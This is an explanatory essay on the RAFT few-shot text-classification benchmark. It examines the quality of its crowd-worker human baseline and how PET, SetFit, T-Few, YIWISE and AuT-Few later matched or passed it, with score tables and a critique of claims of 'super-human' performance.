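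The crowd's smaller lead over GPT-3 on the four specialist tasks is weaker evidence for the value of expertise than it seems. The crowd scored no lower on those tasks, averaging .75 against .73 on the rest. Its lead shrank because GPT-3 did better on them, averaging .71 against .58. The crowd's best score was on the legal sentences, which Alex and colleagues thought required more legal expertise than the terms of service. Scores on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, because some tasks are harder for everyone. To measure how much expertise helped, Alex and colleagues would have needed experts to label the same texts.

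The RAFT paper says a human baseline should show how well people would label the data if there were no automated system, and acknowledges that for many RAFT tasks those people would not be crowd workers. Someone with legal training would label the legal sentences, for example. The paper invites other researchers to collect stronger baselines.

### How it compares with later standards

Researchers have since become more critical of human baselines. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most claims of "super-human" performance rest on comparisons that lack rigour or adequate documentation. They drew up a checklist for designing and reporting human baselines and used it to review 115 of them.

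Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) criticised SuperGLUE's human baseline, which RAFT's resembles, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* They ask researchers to report how many people labelled each item, what training and guidelines they had, how the final score was calculated and how much they were paid. RAFT does well by this standard, since its paper prints the full instructions and explains the qualification rule, the voting and the pay. RAFT paid $15 an hour, less than SuperGLUE's $23.75 but far more than the $3.60 paid for one of the older datasets in SuperGLUE. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that such low pay helps explain why people did so much worse than machines on that dataset.

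RAFT does less well at describing the workers. Tedeschi and colleagues want papers to report the number of workers and their nationality, languages and areas of expertise. Alex and colleagues name the platform but give none of these details. They call the workers non-experts, which is a reasonable assumption about a general crowdsourcing platform, but readers can't check whether anyone who judged the legal sentences had studied law. The paper also reports only the score of the combined vote. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend publishing individual answers, which would show how well a single worker did and which texts people disagreed about.

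*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar reporting rules for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The RAFT paper falls short of these rules in much the same way, because it explains how it obtained the human answers but gives too little information about the people who provided them.

Tedeschi and colleagues also complain that SuperGLUE scored people on a small sample and machines on the full test set. RAFT did the same. Its crowd labelled 100 of the 150 impact statements but only 2% of the texts in each of the three largest tasks. Alex and colleagues could have reduced this problem by also reporting GPT-3's score on the texts the crowd labelled, since they already had its predictions for every text.

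*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 framework, recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools. RAFT only partly does this. The crowd workers and GPT-3 drew on the same 50 examples and chose from the same labels, but the crowd workers had fuller instructions on some tasks and could search the web. RAFT's rules also allowed automatic systems to search the web, but the GPT-3 baseline didn't use search.

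*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also proposes recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits its aim of comparing AI with people in general. RAFT aimed to find out whether a model could replace the people who would otherwise do a particular job, so it needed people qualified for that job.

*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, comes closer to the expert human baseline that RAFT lacked. Its organisers recruited a separate group of specialists, 74% of them with doctorates, and matched each person's field to the questions. An equivalent for RAFT would have lawyers label the legal sentences and drug-safety specialists label the case reports. Alex and colleagues expected that models would need substantial advances to beat even crowd workers, and greater ones to beat experts.

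## How later systems passed the crowd baseline

In May 2022, eight months after RAFT's release, T-Few became the first system to beat the crowd workers, scoring .758 to their .735. It was built on a model one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3.

Alex and colleagues correctly expected fine-tuning to do better than GPT-3's in-context learning. Every later system in the table below whose method is known relies on fine-tuning. They also expected systems that searched the web to beat those that didn't, but none of these later systems used web search.

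| System | Date of result | Parameters | RAFT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | September 2021 | 175 billion | .627 |
| SetFit, small version | November 2021 | 110 million | .669 |
| PET | November 2021 | 235 million | .696 |
| Crowd workers | September 2021 | n/a | .735 |
| T-Few | May 2022 | 11 billion | .758 |
| SetFit, larger version | September 2022 | 355 million | .713 |
| YIWISE | September 2022 | unknown | .768 |
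| AuT-Few, automatic prompts | October 2023 | 11 billion | .747 |
| AuT-Few, handwritten prompts | October 2023 | 11 billion | .773 |

The RAFT paper raised the concern that the best models for the benchmark would be huge ones owned by private companies, which would widen the gap between small teams and rich laboratories. This concern turned out to be unnecessary, at least on this benchmark. T-Few started from a publicly released model, and its developers at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill could fit it to a new task in half an hour on one graphics processor, for about $2.

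### PET: using several prompts at once

Pattern-exploiting training (PET) is the fill-in-the-gap form of fine-tuning. For RAFT, its developers phrased each task as a question with a gap for the answer. For the medical sentences, the question was whether the sentence was related to an adverse drug effect.

PET avoids having to pick the best prompt, which Perez and colleagues had shown is hard with only a handful of examples. For a task with two categories, its developers wrote four versions of the prompt, with or without the full instructions and with either yes/no or true/false as the possible answers. They trained three models on each version. They then used all twelve models together to label RAFT's unlabelled test texts, as the rules allowed, and trained a final classifier on those labels.

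The developers had first tried the method on news articles, reviews and questions from the web. The final classifier beat even the best single prompt in those trials, according to *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*. Adding nonsense prompts hardly changed its accuracy, even when they outnumbered the sensible ones.

Banking77 needed a different approach, because most of its labels are too long to fit in a one-word gap and many have no labelled example. PET's developers turned the task into yes/no questions about whether a label fits a query. Each labelled example supplied one correct pairing and four wrong ones with randomly chosen labels. The developers used the resulting models to pick the two unlabelled queries that seemed to fit each label best, then trained a second round of models on those queries. PET scored .593 on this task, almost twice GPT-3's .299 and close to the crowd's .607.

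PET's developers report near-human performance on seven of the eleven tasks. One of the seven is evidently the systematic-review task, where PET scored .493 and the crowd .468, but PET got that score by answering "not included" for every paper. The developers noticed this before submitting and left it alone because 49 of the 50 examples had that label. They warn readers not to take results on this task too seriously. PET fell furthest behind the crowd on hate speech, where it scored .483 against the crowd's .722. That gap accounts for more than half of its overall deficit.

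*True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* also gives one of the more useful assessments of RAFT by people who used it. Its authors had rejected SuperGLUE's tasks for their own experiments as too unlike real applications, and they valued RAFT for taking its tasks from practice. But with no labels beyond the 50, they couldn't run ablations, which remove parts of a system one at a time to measure what each contributes, so they never found out whether their Banking77 method needed all its steps. They point out that users face a similar problem, because they can't tell in advance how well PET will do on a new task.

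### SetFit: comparing pairs of texts

PET's developers listed SetFit's leaderboard score of .669 but couldn't find out what model the system used. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) described the method the following year. The lead author, Lewis Tunstall, also co-authored the RAFT paper.

SetFit uses a small model that converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training on pairs of labelled examples adjusts the model so that texts from the same category get similar embeddings and texts from different categories get dissimilar ones. Pairing gives the model more to train on, since 50 examples can form 1,225 pairs. By default, SetFit draws 20 matching and 20 non-matching pairs for each category, or 80 pairs for a task with two categories. A simple statistical classifier, logistic regression, then learns to predict the category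 from the embedding.

SetFit needs no prompt, so users don't have to work out the right wording, and it is cheap to train. In a comparison on other datasets with eight examples per category, Tunstall and colleagues spent about 2.5 cents training the small version of SetFit and $1.05 training T-Few. T-Few was slightly more accurate with eight examples but slightly less accurate with 64.

A larger SetFit model scored .713 on RAFT, better than PET but .022 below the crowd baseline. For someone with a few thousand texts to sort and no specialist hardware, it may well have been the most practical of these systems.

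### T-Few: adjusting a large model with a few numbers

T-Few starts from T0, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on many tasks written out as prompts. It leaves T0's parameters unchanged and learns a set of scaling factors for each new task. At certain points in the model, T-Few multiplies each number passing through by a separate factor. If the numbers are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the factors are (1.1, 0.4, 1.0), the next step receives (2.2, −0.4, 0.5). The factors for each task take up 4.2 megabytes, compared with 41.5 gigabytes for the model.

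Training also discourages two kinds of mistake that matter in classification. It penalises the model for giving high probability to wrong labels as well as for giving low probability to the right one. And it corrects for the length of the label. A model's probability for a label is the product of its probabilities for the label's tokens, so longer labels tend to lose. T-Few instead compares the average of the logarithms over a label's *T* tokens:

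score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_T) / *T*

Suppose "company" is one token with a probability of .30, and "research institute" is two tokens with probabilities of .50 each. Multiplying the token probabilities gives "research institute" .25, so "company" would win. Averaging the log probabilities gives "research institute" log .50 and "company" log .30, so "research institute" wins. When T-Few's developers removed both of these additions, accuracy on a separate set of tasks fell from 72.4% to 68.3%.

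T-Few used the same settings for every RAFT task, so its developers didn't have to use any of the 50 examples to choose them. It also needs much less computation than GPT-3, which has to process the labelled examples again for every text it classifies. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* estimates that GPT-3 needs over 1,000 times as much per text, assuming a prompt with 41 fairly short examples.

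### Was T-Few "super-human"?

T-Few's developers describe its result on RAFT as "super-human performance for the first time", but the individual task scores in their appendix support a weaker claim.

| Task | T-Few | Crowd | T-Few's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI safety research | .736 | .609 | .127 |
| Terms of Service | .750 | .627 | .123 |
| Banking77 | .695 | .607 | .088 |
| Systematic review inclusion | .508 | .468 | .040 |
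| Overruling | .950 | .917 | .033 |
| OneStopEnglish | .676 | .646 | .030 |
| Semiconductor org types | .915 | .908 | .007 |
| Twitter complaints | .879 | .897 | −.018 |
| NeurIPS impact statement risks | .833 | .857 | −.024 |
| ADE Corpus V2 | .804 | .830 | −.026 |
| TweetEval Hate | .586 | .722 | −.136 |

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* calls these figures accuracy, but they are macro F1. The difference matters most on the systematic-review task, where always answering "not included" has high accuracy but a macro F1 of only .493. T-Few's .508 is barely better, so its win over the crowd on this task is almost no evidence that it can screen papers.

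T-Few led on seven of the eleven tasks, but its overall lead comes from two of them, the AI safety papers and the terms of service. T-Few and the crowd both average .761 on the other nine. Alex and colleagues had marked the AI safety and terms of service tasks as requiring specialist knowledge, and the crowd workers were non-experts. T-Few therefore gained its lead where the crowd was the poorest substitute for the people who would normally do the work. Nobody tested a consumer lawyer on the terms of service, so it is unknown whether one would have scored much higher than the crowd's .627.

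Sampling error is another reason for caution, because the crowd labelled only a small part of most test sets. If the crowd's scores behaved like accuracy on 100 texts per task, the standard error of its RAFT score would be very roughly .013, though macro F1 is probably less stable than accuracy when one category is rare. T-Few's lead of .023 is a little under two standard errors, so a 95% interval would run from about zero to .05. T-Few was probably ahead of the crowd on average, but the evidence isn't strong.

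The Banking77 result could weaken the claim further. About 21 of the dataset's labels were probably missing from the crowd's sample. If the scoring counted those labels as zeros, the workers' score on the labels that did appear would be about .83 instead of .607. Using that score would raise their RAFT score to about .755 and remove nearly all of T-Few's lead. This is only a possibility, because the RAFT paper doesn't explain how the scoring handled missing labels.

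Public test labels are a smaller concern, and nothing suggests that T-Few's developers used them. On the two tasks whose labels were not public, T-Few scored .024 below the crowd on one and .007 above it on the other. The crowd did very well on both, which left little room to beat it, so these two results can't show whether public labels helped on the other tasks.

It is fairer to say that T-Few roughly matched a vote of five non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. That was still remarkable for May 2022, given what Alex and colleagues had expected eight months earlier.

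Hate speech is the clearest exception. T-Few scored .136 below the crowd, about three times the sampling error expected from 100 tweets. Part of that gap may again come from the instructions, since T-Few used the standard prompts released with RAFT, and GPT-3's version of the instructions had left out the detailed guidelines that the workers saw. No system in this section reached the crowd's score on the task.

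### YIWISE and AuT-Few

By 5 September 2022, an entry called YIWISE was first on the leaderboard with .768, and the crowd baseline had fallen to fourth. Tunstall and colleagues couldn't find any information about YIWISE, and Tunstall opened a discussion on Hugging Face to ask for its official name. Ought required entrants to submit only predicted labels, so other researchers couldn't learn from the leaderboard how YIWISE had achieved its score.

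YIWISE's scores for individual tasks look much like T-Few's. It beat the crowd by more than .12 on both the AI safety papers and the terms of service. On hate speech it scored .647, the closest of these systems to the crowd. On the systematic-review task it scored .493, the same as a system that always answers "not included".

Aly, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, tried to remove the handwritten prompts from T-Few's method. They first tested how much the prompts mattered across twelve datasets. T-Few averaged 64.2 with carefully written instructions and 62.8 with none. The words that stood for the categories mattered more, and choosing the best set for each dataset by hand raised the average to 66.2.

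Their system, AuT-Few, therefore focuses on finding good category words. It retrieves prompts from the collection used to train the underlying model and generates two new sets of category words, one from the model's predictions and one from words typical of the texts in each category. It then chooses between the new sets and the original labels, partly by cross-validation on the labelled examples. For RAFT, the researchers used Flan-T5, which is newer than T0 and has the same number of parameters.

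AuT-Few scored .747 with automatic prompts and .773 with RAFT's handwritten prompts, which was higher than anything on the leaderboard on 19 October 2023. Aly and colleagues emphasise that the automatic version had the best average rank across tasks among the five systems they compared, but average rank doesn't show how badly a system did on any one task. On hate speech, the automatic version scored .350, below the .366 from always giving the most common answer. The researchers blame a poor choice of category words, and their appendix lists the automatic choices for that task as "Sports" and "World".

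A user relying on the automatic version to find hate speech would have got useless results, and the 50 labelled examples had not revealed the problem. Perez and colleagues had warned against this kind of selection on a small sample. If the automatic version had matched the handwritten one on this task alone, its RAFT score would have been about .762, just above T-Few's.

On the systematic-review task, the handwritten version of AuT-Few scored a macro F1 of .687 and the automatic version .620, while earlier systems had scored no higher than about .51. The higher score implies an F1 of roughly .4 for the papers that belonged in the review, which is far too low to replace a human screener. Still, AuT-Few found some of the right papers after seeing at most one example of a relevant paper. Since both versions did well, most of the improvement probably came from the newer model or the changes to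 training, although Aly and colleagues didn't test this on RAFT.

The handwritten version leads T-Few overall because of this task and the articles for English learners, where it scored .847 to T-Few's .676. On the other nine tasks, its average was lower than T-Few's.

### What happened to the leaderboard

AuT-Few was one of the last entries. In July 2022 the leaderboard had at least 21, counting a trial submission by a user who appears in *Submit successfully but no news* (CaffreyR, 2022). By October 2023 the crowd baseline had fallen to fifth place. Around the same time, another user complained on Hugging Face that a valid submission hadn't appeared on the leaderboard. Aly and colleagues thank Tunstall for helping them submit theirs.

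The last change to the files in Ought's *raft-leaderboard*, on 26 November 2023, was a maintenance message. Ought had spun off Elicit two months earlier, which probably explains why nobody maintained the leaderboard. In January 2024 a user opened a discussion titled *When do you plan to admit new submissions?* By the spring, the only reply was from another user with the same question. The same person posted *The leaderboard is broken* in July. The page still showed an error in June 2026.

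RAFT was meant to track which improvements in language models would bring practical benefits, but its leaderboard stopped working before most models now in use were released. Without it, researchers can't get an official score for a model from 2025 or 2026. They could rebuild nine of the eleven tasks from public labels, but those labels may be in a recent model's training data.
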